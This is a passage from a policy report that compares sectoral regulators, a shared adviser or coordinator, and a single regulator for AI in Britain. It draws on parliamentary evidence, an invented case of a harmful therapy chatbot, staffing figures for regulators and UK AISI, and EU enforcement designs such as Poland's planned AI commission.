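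The evidence from healthcare therefore gives the sectoral model qualified support. The sector's own regulator found the faults, and a commission that knew the field proposed detailed remedies. But these need stronger powers, and the government and the MHRA have yet to decide which remedies to adopt. Even a well-designed system will also need hospitals with the staff to monitor it, which Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, called "the real test".

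### Finance

Finance is a harder test because its regulators are well resourced and have supervised banks' mathematical models for years. If they are slow to deal with AI, they can't easily blame a lack of money or experience. The main regulators are the Bank of England, which looks after the stability of the financial system, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat their customers.

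In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published in January, MPs on the Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of moving too slowly. They said this "wait and see" approach risked serious harm to consumers and the financial system. The committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to find out how firms would cope if AI set off a market shock. It also wanted the Treasury to use its power, in place since the end of 2024, to designate technology suppliers as "critical third parties", which lets financial regulators oversee companies that are not themselves financial firms. More than a year later, ministers had designated none, and the committee could not see why.

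Wiles (2026) reported in *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* that all three rejected the charge. They relied on the technology-neutral argument. The FCA pointed to the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and to rules that make senior managers personally accountable. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Treasury added that these rules already oblige firms to manage the risks of AI.

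The Bank gave the fullest answer, in a letter from its deputy governor, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She listed principles that the Bank had issued in 2023 for the models banks use, which cover any kind of model but were written with AI in mind. She also described roundtables with banks and insurers, a regular survey of AI use and a joint forum with the FCA and industry. The Bank was running simulations to see whether AI trading agents might all sell at once in a crisis. She agreed that stress tests were useful and said the Bank was studying AI scenarios to inform its wider testing, but she did not promise a separate AI test.

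Most of the items on this long list involve gathering information. Breeden defended this by saying that financial firms did not yet seem to be using the more advanced kinds of AI in ways that threatened the whole system, though she accepted that the risk could grow quickly. If she was right, it was reasonable for the Bank to study the problem first, but less obviously so for the FCA, because the consumers it protects can lose money to a bad automated decision long before the financial system is in danger.

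On 13 July the regulators partly met the committee's request by beginning to oversee the first four critical third parties. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names them as units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all listed as providers of cloud and technology services. The committee had also asked for the major AI providers to be included, but the list has no specialist developer of AI models.

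A week earlier the FCA had published the Mills Review, which it had commissioned on the future of AI in retail finance. The review found the FCA's principles a credible foundation, according to *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026). But it concluded that supervisors could no longer look at one firm at a time, because many firms now depend on the same AI systems and could all go wrong together. The FCA welcomed the report as support for its approach. A&O Shearman expects the FCA to keep its main rules and to review the limits of its remit within three to six months (*Report issued by the Mills Review*, 2026).

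### Who answers for the model?

The most serious objection to the sectoral approach follows from the Mills Review's worry about shared systems: no regulator is responsible for the AI model itself. Ofcom's powers cover services, the MHRA's medical devices, the FCA's financial firms and the ICO's personal data. Breeze told the human rights committee that Ofcom valued its work with UK AISI because "we do not have powers into that upstream layer", meaning the development of models. Malcolm accepted that there were open questions about foundation (general-purpose) models. If one such model had a dangerous fault, a hospital, a bank and a recruitment firm using it might each hear from a different regulator, while its developer might hear from none.

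Defenders reply that Parliament can extend the law wherever a gap turns out to matter. In the chatbot example Narayan described, ministers reviewed online safety, found that some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act, and asked Parliament for powers to bring them in. They also separately clarified developers' criminal liability for models that can create child sexual abuse material. The oversight of cloud companies in finance shows that a sector's rules can reach a supplier several steps away from the customer. Extending the law case by case keeps each change small and gives Parliament a specific harm to debate.

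Some gaps in oversight are also deliberate. Breeze explained that Ofcom does not police legal disinformation aimed at adults because Parliament decided against it when passing the Online Safety Act. A new AI regulator would not settle whether that decision was right.

Extending the law one sector at a time fails unless someone notices each gap and acts on it. Police forces first used live facial recognition in 2016, and ten years later Stephenson told MPs that the government was only now looking into regulating it. The powers over chatbots were still unused in mid-October 2026. When Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether anyone had carried out the review of gaps in AI regulation that MPs requested in 2023, he said he had not seen a single review of that kind and could not speak for regulators outside his department. Australia's plan is better on this point because it at least gives regulators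 somewhere to report a gap.

Taken too far, this reply also damages the rest of the case. If Parliament gave Ofcom, the MHRA, the FCA and the ICO powers over the companies that develop models, a developer would answer to four authorities for one model, and to more as other regulators caught up. Defenders of the sectoral model object to the same kind of duplication when someone proposes an AI regulator. They could avoid it by leaving the uses of AI with existing regulators and accepting one authority for the few companies that build frontier models. Their own arguments give them little reason to refuse, because knowing how a hospital ward or a trading floor works does not help anyone judge whether a model can break out of its test environment.

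## The case for a shared adviser or coordinator behind many regulators

Supporters of a shared adviser or coordinator agree with defenders of sectoral regulation that sector regulators know their own fields best. They also agree with advocates of a single regulator that few sector regulators can examine the model inside a product, and that nobody has the job of looking across all sectors. They would therefore give one shared body the technical staff and the job of looking across sectors, and leave legal powers with the regulators that hold them now.

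Borgogno and Perrazzelli (2025), of the Bank of Italy, argue in *From principles to practice* that it is impractical for each authority to tackle AI alone. An authority with a limited budget puts its existing duties first and learns about new technology when it can. If all thirteen British regulators with an AI remit built their own teams, they would duplicate much of the work and might still reach different conclusions. Borgogno and Perrazzelli also worry that a company may take bigger risks if it thinks its supervisors cannot understand what it is doing.

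A shared body might also spot faults that no single regulator would. Borgogno and Perrazzelli cite surveys in which three providers supply nearly half of the third-party AI models in use. If an update made one of those models worse at reading dates, the financial regulator might get a few odd complaints about loan applications and the health regulator a few about appointment letters. Neither would have much reason to suspect the model, but a body that saw both sets of complaints would.

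Existing regulators already deal with the companies they supervise, as financial supervisors do with banks, which is an advantage of leaving powers with them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that about a quarter of the AI rules it collected came through regimes for particular sectors, such as finance or health. These rules reach companies through existing relationships, but a financial supervisor has much less influence over companies that have never been financial firms, such as most AI developers.

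### Four forms, from weakest to strongest

A voluntary forum is the easiest to set up, because regulators need only agree to meet. They can share what they know, publish joint guidance and warn one another about a company. But a forum cannot make a member attend or settle an argument between two members. When the DRCF was new, peers on the Lords Communications and Digital Committee worried that it had no robust way to resolve conflicts between regulators, according to IET's *Peers call for major revamp to digital regulation in fast changing sector*.

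A technical adviser supplies expertise that regulators may lack. UK AISI already does some of this, and the Tony Blair Institute paper, written with people from industry, universities and civil society, proposes giving AISI a legal mandate to pass information about models to sector regulators. Under the proposal, regulators could also use AISI's testing tools and its access to developers. The paper suggests copying the National Data Guardian, which is legally independent of the health department and issues guidance but leaves regulatory powers to the ICO. An adviser of this kind can tell a regulator that a model is faulty but has no authority to decide which regulator should act.

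A coordinator set up by law has a duty to look across all the regulators and report what they are missing. Ireland's AI Office, planned as the central coordinator for the bodies enforcing the EU's AI Act, is close to this form. In Britain, the Committee on Standards in Public Life recommended in 2020 that the government's advisory Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation become an assurance body. Legal Futures reported that this would have given the centre an independent legal footing and the job of finding gaps in regulation. The centre never became independent, which the Tony Blair Institute paper says made it less effective. A statutory coordinator would be harder to neglect and could report gaps with authority, though only Parliament could fill them.

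The strongest form of coordination is a coordinator whose decisions bind the regulators. It could name the regulator that leads on a case or order two regulators to apply the same test. The European Data Protection Board has a similar power to settle disputes between national data protection authorities. Binding decisions would settle disagreements that a forum can only discuss, but they would also let the coordinator overrule a regulator on a subject that Parliament gave to that regulator. Ofcom's wish for any coordinating body to delegate to it suggests that established regulators would resist this. Even this coordinator could only distribute existing powers, so it could not appoint a regulator for a product that no statute covers.

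### How a regulator would get help

Suppose the FCA suspects that a bank's AI assistant steers customers who are in debt towards new loans. The FCA first has to turn this legal worry into a question that somebody can test, such as how often the assistant suggests more borrowing to a customer who has said she cannot pay her bills. Asking whether the assistant treats customers fairly is too vague.

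The FCA then uses its own powers to get the bank's records, including the instructions the bank gave the model. It needs a legal route for sharing this confidential material with the adviser. The Tony Blair Institute's proposal deals mainly with information passing from the adviser to regulators, so a statute would have to cover both directions. If the adviser also wants to examine the underlying model, it has to ask the developer.

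The adviser might invent several hundred customers and run their conversations through the assistant, changing one detail at a time. It would then run the same conversations on the model without the bank's instructions. If the model recommends loans in both versions, the developer is probably at fault, and if it does so only in the bank's version, the bank probably is. A financial supervisor without AI specialists would struggle to tell which was at fault, and therefore whom to pursue.

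The adviser sends back a report giving the rate of bad advice, the likely cause and how sure the adviser is. The FCA decides whether the bank broke the law, because it knows what a fair lender should do and what the Consumer Duty requires, and it can then order a change or impose a fine. If the bank appeals, the adviser's staff may have to explain their methods to a tribunal. This could be awkward for an institute that gets access to developers' models by promising discretion.

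If the FCA ignores the report, nothing happens under a voluntary forum or an adviser with no right to publish, and the public may never know. A statutory coordinator could tell Parliament. The law could also require the FCA to reply within a fixed time and give its reasons, though the FCA would still make the decision. Only a coordinator with binding powers could order the FCA to act.

Some of this already happens informally. Andrew Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom's strongest link with UK AISI is between its online safety work and the institute's societal harms unit. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the institute's contact with Ofcom was meant to help Ofcom use its powers both before and after a product's release. Neither described a duty for the institute to help or for Ofcom to respond.

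### Lord Holmes's AI Authority

The private member's bill that Lord Holmes introduced in November 2023 is the most fully drafted British proposal for a statutory coordinator. The *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* would create an AI Authority with eleven functions. The first two are to "ensure" that relevant regulators take account of AI and that their approaches align. The Authority would also analyse gaps in regulators' responsibilities and coordinate a review of whether existing law, such as product safety, privacy and consumer protection law, is adequate for AI.

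The Authority would also monitor risks across the economy, try to anticipate new ones, assess how well the whole regulatory system works and educate the public. It would support sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. It would accredit independent AI auditors, and any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would have to let them audit it. Anyone training a model would have to give the Authority a record of the third-party data used.

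Opening the second-reading debate on the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* in 2024, Holmes told peers he was not proposing a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator". He said the Authority would not be much bigger in scope than a unit the government was planning. He asked where someone should go if AI software had wrongly kept them off a job shortlist.

The bill does not fully meet his point. None of the Authority's eleven functions is to take complaints, so the rejected applicant would still have to find the right regulator. The Authority would have to "ensure" alignment, but the bill gives it no express power to direct regulators and does not define which ones are "relevant". The Authority must have regard to the bill's principles, which come largely from the 2023 white paper, but they place no new duty on Ofcom or the MHRA. Lord Harper told the Lords in June that he would support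 a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt the principles. That would give Holmes's coordinator a duty to hold regulators to.

The Authority would also be less secure than statutory bodies usually are. Ministers could change its functions or dissolve it after consulting whomever they thought appropriate, provided both Houses approved. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2025 including establishment of AI Authority* notes that the power to dissolve it remained in the version Holmes introduced in March 2025. The UK Parliament's record of the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) shows that in that session the bill received only a first reading, which is a formality without debate.

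Holmes pressed the government again on 4 June 2026, in a Lords debate on whether AI needs a law covering every sector. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister in the business and technology departments, replied with the usual defence of the sectoral model and said that the government would regulate most AI at the point of use (Hansard, 2026). Ministers had written to 19 regulators in January, asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI, and were paying for some regulators to build up their skills.

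Holmes then asked what happens in a field with no competent regulator, and how a citizen who meets AI in health, tax and education can expect consistent treatment. Lloyd answered only the second question. She said that consistency is not always the most important principle, and that a regulator of energy markets, for example, has to think about decarbonisation and should weigh AI against its own statutory aims.

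Her answer is a good argument against uniform rules but a weak one against the Authority's job of finding gaps, which would not require regulators to agree with one another. Ministers also carried out a form of coordination when they wrote to 19 regulators for their plans. But the letters asked how each regulator would help innovation within its field, so the plans are unlikely to reveal a field that no regulator covers.

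### An invented case: the therapy chatbot

In one invented case, a small company abroad, with no office or staff in Britain, sells a chatbot that runs on another firm's model. Its advertisements promise "therapy in your pocket", but its terms of service describe a companion for entertainment. A 13-year-old in Leeds tells the chatbot that she has been skipping lunch to lose weight. It praises her willpower and suggests that she skip breakfast too. Her father finds the conversation and wants somebody to act.

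The setting is plausible, since Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children use chatbots more than adults do, and that both turn to them for companionship. The table follows the father's complaint through three designs: one regulator for all AI, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposes; the existing regulators alone; and the existing regulators supported by a technical adviser and a statutory coordinator.

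| | One regulator for all AI | Existing regulators alone | Existing regulators with adviser and coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the complaint | The AI regulator | Ofcom, the MHRA or the ICO, whichever the father tries | The same three; the coordinator could redirect it if the law gave it that job |
| Can demand documents | The AI regulator, from both companies | Each regulator, within its remit | Each regulator, within its remit |
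| Can test the model | The AI regulator | Each can try out the chatbot; none has a general right to test the model beneath it | The adviser, if the developer agrees |
| Can stop the chatbot | The AI regulator | The MHRA, if it is a medical device; Ofcom through a court, if the Online Safety Act applies; the ICO, by stopping the use of personal data | The same three, on the same conditions |
| Where it can stall | Classifying the product; clinical judgement; reaching a company abroad | Deciding whose case it is; reaching a company abroad | The developer's consent; a gap in every remit; reaching a company abroad |

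Under the single regulator, the father has one place to go. The regulator could also pursue the developer, because *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the committee would place duties of due diligence on everyone in the supply chain according to their role. A therapy chatbot for teenagers ought to count as high-risk, so the company should have sought approval before selling it. A company that describes its product as entertainment probably would not have asked, and the regulator would learn of it only from the complaint. The regulator's staff would then need clinical advice. A chatbot that praises a child for missing meals is easy to judge, but the MHRA or a psychologist would have to judge whether a chatbot handled a panic attack properly.

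The case may never properly begin if it is left to the existing regulators. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, explains that the Act covers services with links to the UK, so a foreign company is not exempt. The chatbot might still be out of scope because it talks to one child at a time and probably falls into the gap that Narayan described to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. In December, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport opened a seven-week consultation on closing the gap (*Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). However, the proposals concern illegal content, and telling a child to skip breakfast may well be legal.

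Ofcom might therefore send the father to the MHRA. The MHRA can have the product withdrawn if it accepts the advertisements as a claim to treat illness, but it has no case if it accepts the terms of service. The ICO could still ask why the company was collecting a child's health information, and an order to stop using that information might shut down the chatbot. But the ICO would be judging how the company handled data from the conversation, while the father is complaining about the advice.

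An adviser and a coordinator help most with this sort of confusion. The coordinator could bring the three regulators together. Breeze gave the line between companion and therapy chatbots as an example of what such a body would need to sort out. The adviser could test whether the bad advice came from the company's instructions or from the model. If it came from the model, other companies' chatbots probably have the same fault, and every regulator would want to know.

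The adviser might also get the developer to fix the problem. Lloyd told peers that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had strengthened their safeguards because of UK AISI's findings. A developer that cared about its reputation could correct the model or cut off the chatbot company, which might protect children sooner than a legal case against a company with no assets in Britain. But nobody in this design could force the developer to do either.

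If the chatbot falls outside every regulator's remit, the coordinator can record the gap and recommend a change in the law. That may protect another child in a year or two, but it would not help the father. A coordinator with binding powers could make the MHRA take the case only if the MHRA already had the power to act. The single regulator does better here because the committee's bill would give it new powers, but Parliament could give the same powers to Ofcom or the MHRA.

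Under all three designs, regulators would struggle to enforce rules against some companies, especially small ones based abroad. Breeze told the human rights committee that big technology firms want to stay in the British market, whereas small, risky services based abroad have less reason to cooperate. A new AI regulator would need the power to ask a court to block such services, as Ofcom can, and like Ofcom it would struggle if the company reappeared under another name.

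### Blurred responsibility, ignored advice and delay

Holmes (2026) argues that several regulators without AI expertise "look like no competent regulator at all". He was criticising the present system, but critics can turn the argument on his remedy, because an adviser and a coordinator would be two more bodies to blame. After a death, the bereaved family would have to work out which body had failed. The regulator could say it relied on the adviser's tests, the adviser could say it answered only the question put to it, and the coordinator could say it had no power to intervene.

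The best reply to this objection is to make one regulator answerable for each case from the day it arrives. The law could require the first regulator to receive a complaint to keep it until another formally accepts it. It could also require the adviser to publish its findings once a case ends, so everyone could see what the regulator knew when it decided. These rules would remove much of the objection's force. The objection remains strong against a voluntary forum, which has no authority to make a regulator keep a case. Holmes's bill contains neither rule.

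Critics also say that advice without power is easy to ignore. Sometimes a regulator should ignore it, because an adviser who knows models may not know, for example, that nurses already double-check a certain kind of result. Requiring regulators to explain why they reject advice would separate good refusals from lazy ones. The Tony Blair Institute paper goes further, arguing that UK AISI is useful partly because it is not a regulator. Developers work with it as a trusted technical body, and the paper argues that enforcement powers would undermine that trust.

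The same lack of status makes an adviser easy to abolish. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, warned in the June debate that a future government could close or repurpose UK AISI overnight. He had proposed a bill to make it an independent statutory body. Narayan had told the human rights committee in February that he saw no reason to change the institute's design, since it already had unmatched access to models before release.

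Coordination also takes time. Breeze said that the DRCF's four members were "about right", partly because a bigger group is harder to coordinate. Four regulators form six pairs that may need to talk, thirteen form 78, and the 19 that received ministers' letters form 171. Most pairs will rarely have anything to discuss, but nobody knows in advance which ones will need to talk. With a central body, each regulator needs only one link, which is a good argument for a coordinator over a forum.

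However, regulators may have to wait for a central body's help if many request tests at once. Narayan explained that UK AISI changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" because the government wanted it to keep the national security implications of AI in mind. An exams regulator with a question about marking software could wait a long time while the institute tests a model that helps people write computer viruses. A shared adviser would need money and staff set aside for sector regulators. When the Tony Blair Institute paper appeared in 2024, the government had allocated £10 million to build up regulators' own AI skills and £400 million to UK AISI.

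The case for a shared adviser or coordinator is weaker for frontier models, because a coordinator relies on existing regulators, and they have few powers over developers. UK AISI can find a dangerous capability and tell the developer, the security services and ministers, but there is no regulator it can refer the case to. The Tony Blair Institute paper, otherwise the fullest defence of shared advice behind sector regulators, accepts that a new regulator for frontier AI may eventually be needed.

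## Expertise: many regulators or one pool of specialists

Whichever design it chooses, a government has to find officials who can examine an AI system, and AI companies can usually offer them higher pay. Britain's staffing figures show how unevenly this skill is currently spread among regulators. The EU allows a wider comparison because its member states are applying one law through very different designs.

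### Who employs the specialists in Britain

Ofcom is the best example for the sectoral side. Andrew Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026 that Ofcom had "around 100 tech experts and around 60 AI and machine learning experts". He did not say whether the 60 were among the 100. He called the pace of change Ofcom's biggest challenge but said it had the resources to meet it. Ofcom estimates that the Online Safety Act covers around 150,000 services. That is about 2,500 for each AI specialist, and some of those specialists presumably work on broadcasting or telecoms. The ratio overstates the workload, because Ofcom will never need to inspect most of these services, but Ofcom still has to choose its cases carefully.

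The EHRC has far fewer resources. Mary-Ann Stephenson told the same hearing that its frozen budget of £17.1 million a year was the minimum it needed in 2012 to do what the law required. It has since taken on extra work, including on gender pay gap reporting. She expected a small cost-of-living rise for 2026/27.

More legal powers would do little to fix this. Stephenson said that the EHRC could already demand the data behind a system that seemed to discriminate, but that it lacked capacity. With more money, it would look at social security and criminal justice. In early 2025 ministers had promised to ask regulators what capacity they would need before the next spending review. Stephenson said nobody had asked the EHRC.

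The ICO is much bigger, with 1,051 permanent staff in March 2025, according to Decision Marketing's *Complaints to the ICO soar as performance takes a hit*. It spent £106.4 million in 2025/26, including £79.6 million on staff, according to its *Financial Report* (2026). Most of its income comes from a fee that organisations pay for handling personal data, and its total income grew by a fifth in a year. That gives it some ability to compete for staff. A minister said in a parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Information Commissioner's Office*, that the ICO's staff costs had risen partly because of market rates for technical expertise.

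How much of this money the ICO spends on AI is unknown. In reply to a freedom of information request, the ICO (2025) said that it could not work out a budget for AI because its teams do that work alongside other projects. This makes its AI expertise hard to measure, but defenders of sectoral regulation could reasonably count the mix of work as a strength, because someone who investigates both recruitment algorithms and leaked customer databases learns a good deal about how employers treat data.

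The drawback is that other work can crowd out the work on AI. The ICO received 76,743 data protection complaints in 2025/26, almost twice as many as the year before. *The ICO at a turning point* (Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that it answered 69.5% of them within six months, down from 98.4%. A regulator whose backlog grows that fast will be tempted to move its most capable people onto it and postpone a slow technical inquiry into one company's model.

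The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the largest concentration of technical staff. It has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, its June 2026 advert for a new head. It received £66 million in 2025/26, nearly four times the EHRC's whole budget. DSIT (2025), the science and technology department at the time, planned to give it £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 to continue its existing work.

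On 24 October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million, without specifying the period. The money would raise the institute's budget by half, to £90 million a year, if spread evenly over the four years of the earlier plan, or triple it if spent in a single year. The £120 million is about seven times what the EHRC gets each year for all its duties.

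Even with this money, UK AISI pays less than industry. Most of its job offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, including a technical allowance, and it advertised the director's post at £100,000 to £162,500. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note this gap in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, but judge that UK AISI has been effective at bringing top technical people into government.

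Part of the explanation is that the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, let the institute hire some people without the usual open competition. Open competitions can take months. According to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AI specialists are used to starting work about a week after applying. UK AISI's department told the commission that the skills it needed "could not be found across government". The exemption first covered a small number of people, who had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews, and the commission later raised the limit.

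The commission has since extended the method to other organisations, so the advantage is not unique to a central institute. But the commission describes exceptions of this kind as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period, so an institute that relies on them has to keep finding replacements.

The other part of the explanation is harder to copy. The AI Security Institute's *About* lists leaders who came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its researchers have priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and they often see models before the public does, although developers have no legal duty to show them. A good researcher may accept a lower salary for such colleagues and access. A regulator with a handful of AI staff cannot offer them, and neither could a new single regulator unless it took over the institute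 or built something similar.

However, the specialists Britain has pooled mostly work on different problems from those regulators bring. The institute's research agenda covers cyber security, chemical and biological risks, alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend), control of AI systems and societal resilience. The last is closest to the work of Ofcom or the EHRC. A researcher who can measure whether a model would help someone make a pathogen could learn to test a benefits system for bias, but would have to set aside other work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset.

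### Sharing out sixty people

The argument for pooling is that dividing specialists among many regulators leaves each with too few. If Britain had 60 AI specialists and divided them equally among the 13 regulators whose remits touch AI, each would get fewer than five. In reality, Ofcom alone has about 60 and others have very few. Giving all 13 a team the size of Ofcom's would take 780 people, several times the technical staff of UK AISI.

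Five specialists can usefully read a developer's test results, notice that the company tested its chatbot only in English, and tell their colleagues which documents to demand. They would struggle to design a large set of tests, run them on a model, check the results and defend them before a tribunal, especially if one specialist was on leave and another had just left to join a developer.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a serious case occupies ten specialists for a month, and that each of the 13 regulators has a one in four chance of facing such a case in any given month. On average, about three regulators would need help each month. With five specialists each, none could staff its own case. A pool of 60 could handle six cases at once, and more than six would come up in only about one month in 40. Pooling works here because each regulator rarely needs specialists but needs many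 at once, which is also why neighbouring towns share a specialist fire crew.

The result depends heavily on the size of the cases. If three people could handle a typical case, small teams inside the regulators would manage without a queue, and they would know the company better than a central pool would. A lot of regulatory work on AI is probably like this. The child benefit errors at HM Revenue and Customs came from poor travel records, and an official who understood those records could have found the problem without knowing much about machine learning.

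The calculation also assumes that cases arrive independently. They may not, because many companies build on the same few models. A fault in one of those models could send several regulators to the pool in the same month and stretch its staff. But a pool is also most useful in this situation, because it would need to examine the faulty model only once.

Differences in pay make the distribution of specialists even more unequal. If each regulator recruits for itself, specialists will tend to go to the regulators that can afford them and do work they find interesting. The areas where the Ada Lovelace Institute found oversight weakest, such as recruitment and education, have no well-funded regulator to compete for specialists. Pooling would let a government decide where specialists are most needed. Regulators could reduce the problem without a merger by hiring and training together, as the members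 of the DRCF have begun to do.

### What the sum leaves out

Regulators need legal expertise as well as AI expertise, and the number of AI specialists per regulator measures only their AI expertise. Imagine that a warehouse company uses software to sift job applications, and that the software rejects far more women than men. A machine learning specialist can establish this, and may be able to trace it to a question about lifting heavy boxes. But under the Equality Act, a requirement that disadvantages women can be lawful if it is a proportionate way to meet a legitimate aim. To judge that, somebody has to find out how heavy the boxes are, how often staff lift them by hand and whether a trolley would do. Unlike a pool of AI specialists, the EHRC has lawyers who deal with questions like these.

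Governments have had a similar debate about financial supervision. Richard Abrams and Michael Taylor, writing for the International Monetary Fund in 2000, argued that merging supervisors makes better use of scarce specialists, because public bodies struggle to keep people with marketable skills. But when Norway went further and had the same examiners supervise both banks and insurers, the loss of specialised knowledge outweighed the gains in consistency. Both examples come from *Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026), a study from the Berlin think tank interface. Jan Króliński expanded it from the research behind his account of the EU's enforcement gap, discussed earlier.

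Norway's experience is a serious warning for a single AI regulator, since banks and insurers have much more in common than hospitals and police forces do. But it is evidence against generalist examiners, which a single regulator need not use. It could have separate teams for health, policing and lending, with a shared group of engineers. That would again spread a limited number of experts across sectors, this time within one authority. Poland's planned AI authority is to have 70 expert staff, and the EU's AI Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, from education to border control. That is fewer than nine experts for each area, even if none of them work on AI in medical devices or machinery.

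Sector knowledge isn't enough to make the case for existing regulators either. Financial supervisors know their industry better than other regulators know theirs, yet MPs on the Treasury Committee accused them of being too slow on AI. A regulator may also know its sector so well that it trusts a familiar company's account of an unfamiliar product. Sector knowledge helps officials recognise a harmful result, but it is less useful for working out which part of a system produced it.

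Regulators can get some technical skill without hiring specialists. The ICO, for example, has a new power to demand reports from outside experts, which William Malcolm told the human rights committee would let it "look under the hood" at how companies build and test their models. These experts could come from Britain's AI testing and auditing firms, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit with 12,500 jobs. They suggest that UK AISI help set the requirements for testing firms and that the UK Accreditation Service, which already accredits laboratories and inspectors, certify the firms that meet them.

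Shared tools can also spread expertise between bodies. UK AISI has published its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and safety institutes in several countries have adopted it. A standard tool could let a regulator's five specialists run tests they could not have built, though they would still need to choose the right ones. A regulator that relies on outside help also needs a few capable people of its own who can tell a good report from a bad one.

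### How the EU divides the work

Under the AI Act, the AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most uses of AI, including high-risk ones such as software that sifts job applications. British ministers have so far avoided making this distinction in law. The division needs fewer specialists because a developer offers much the same model in all 27 EU countries, so one team can examine it for all of them. Uses differ more from country to country, as do the institutions that understand them.

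Besides its market surveillance authorities, each member state needs a notifying authority, which approves the outside organisations that audit high-risk products before sale. The European AI Board, with one representative from each country, advises on how to apply the law consistently but cannot take over a case.

This division is weakest when a product falls under both levels of regulator. Suppose a small Spanish company builds a recruitment tool on an American developer's model, and the tool marks down applicants with foreign names. A national authority oversees the tool and has to cooperate with the AI Office, which oversees the model. When interface published its study, the two levels had no clear guidance on how to investigate together or request information from each other. If the national authority had skilled staff, it could show the AI Office where the fault lay. Otherwise it would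 have to rely on what the companies told it.

The EU's AI Office is fairly small. It had more than 125 staff in early 2026, some of whom work on policy, research and international matters. UK AISI had about 200 a few months later. The comparison is rough because the two do different jobs, but the EU has given its smaller office the power to inspect models and fine their developers, which UK AISI lacks.

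### One law and 27 designs

The Act lets each country decide which bodies will enforce its rules on uses of AI. Governments had until August 2025 to name them, and most missed the deadline. By early 2026, nine had named them, ten had a draft law or a proposal, and eight had announced nothing formal. Of the 19 with at least a proposal, 17 chose to spread market surveillance among several regulators.

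| Country | Market surveillance authorities, named or proposed by early 2026 | New AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 | A commission with all the enforcement powers |
| Lithuania | 1, the existing communications regulator | None for this purpose |
| Germany | 2 | None for this purpose |
| Spain | 7, including the data protection agency and the central bank | An AI agency, founded in 2023 |
| Ireland | 13 | A coordinating office without enforcement powers |
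| France | 14 | None for this purpose |

The number of authorities is, on its own, a poor guide to expertise. Spain's system appears dispersed, but the country also set up a specialist agency two years before the deadline, and that agency had about 30 staff by mid-2025. Lithuania's appears centralised, but the communications regulator in charge will have to learn about exams and job interviews. Dividing the work among 14 bodies, as in France, can bring in knowledge of each field, but it can also leave each body without an engineer. The result in France will depend on how much its government spends.

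### Poland's single commission

Poland is the only member state building a new institution to do all its market surveillance. The Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI) would cover every AI system within the Act except general-purpose models. In the impact assessment for its draft law, the Ministry of Digital Affairs argued that Poland has too few AI specialists and that regulators building separate teams would compete for them. It concluded that a single authority would cost less than requiring every regulator to develop its own AI skills.

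The reasoning is sound, but incomplete. It is strongest for a country that cannot match private salaries, and the ministry did not claim that Poland could. But it compares one authority only with many regulators that each build a full team, and leaves out the option of a shared adviser. Saving on specialists is a good reason to employ the engineers together, but a weaker reason to transfer the legal powers to one authority as well.

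In September 2025, Poland's digital ministry initially proposed a legally separate office to support the country's AI commission, with 100 staff by 2027 and about 448 million złoty (€105 million) over ten years. The Ministry of Finance objected that the AI Act did not require a new public body. It suggested giving the work to a unit inside the digital ministry, and later to the telecoms regulator.

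The compromise, which a government committee approved in February 2026, keeps the commission but places its staff in the digital ministry. It also cuts the ten-year cost by 38%, to about 278 million złoty (€65 million), and the planned staff to 70. That is roughly €90,000 a year for each post, which has to cover equipment and all other costs as well as pay. A central authority can stop regulators outbidding one another for specialists, but it still has to compete with industry on pay.

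Placing the staff in the ministry may do more harm than the cut. The commission's chair was originally going to control hiring and other personnel decisions for the unit, but the late February draft left those decisions with the ministry's director general, who only has to cooperate with the chair. The commission would therefore not choose its own experts, even though its expertise is the reason for having it. The draft law does say that the commission's members, and the officials working for them, are independent when they enforce the Act, but those officials would depend on the ministry for their careers.

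The drafters tried to make up for missing sector knowledge by giving commission seats to four existing regulators, which oversee competition and consumer protection, finance, broadcasting, and telecoms. None of them knows much about hospitals, schools or the police, where AI has some of its riskiest uses. A Social Council of nine to 15 outside experts would also advise the commission, but its members would be unpaid and the commission could ignore their advice.

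The draft would also increase the demand for expertise by letting companies ask the commission for a binding opinion on how the Act applies to a particular product. A small firm could use this to find out whether its software counted as high-risk before spending money on compliance. To write each opinion, staff would need to understand both the product and the setting in which customers would use it, and the same 70 people would also be responsible for inspections.

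### Ireland's thirteen regulators and a central office
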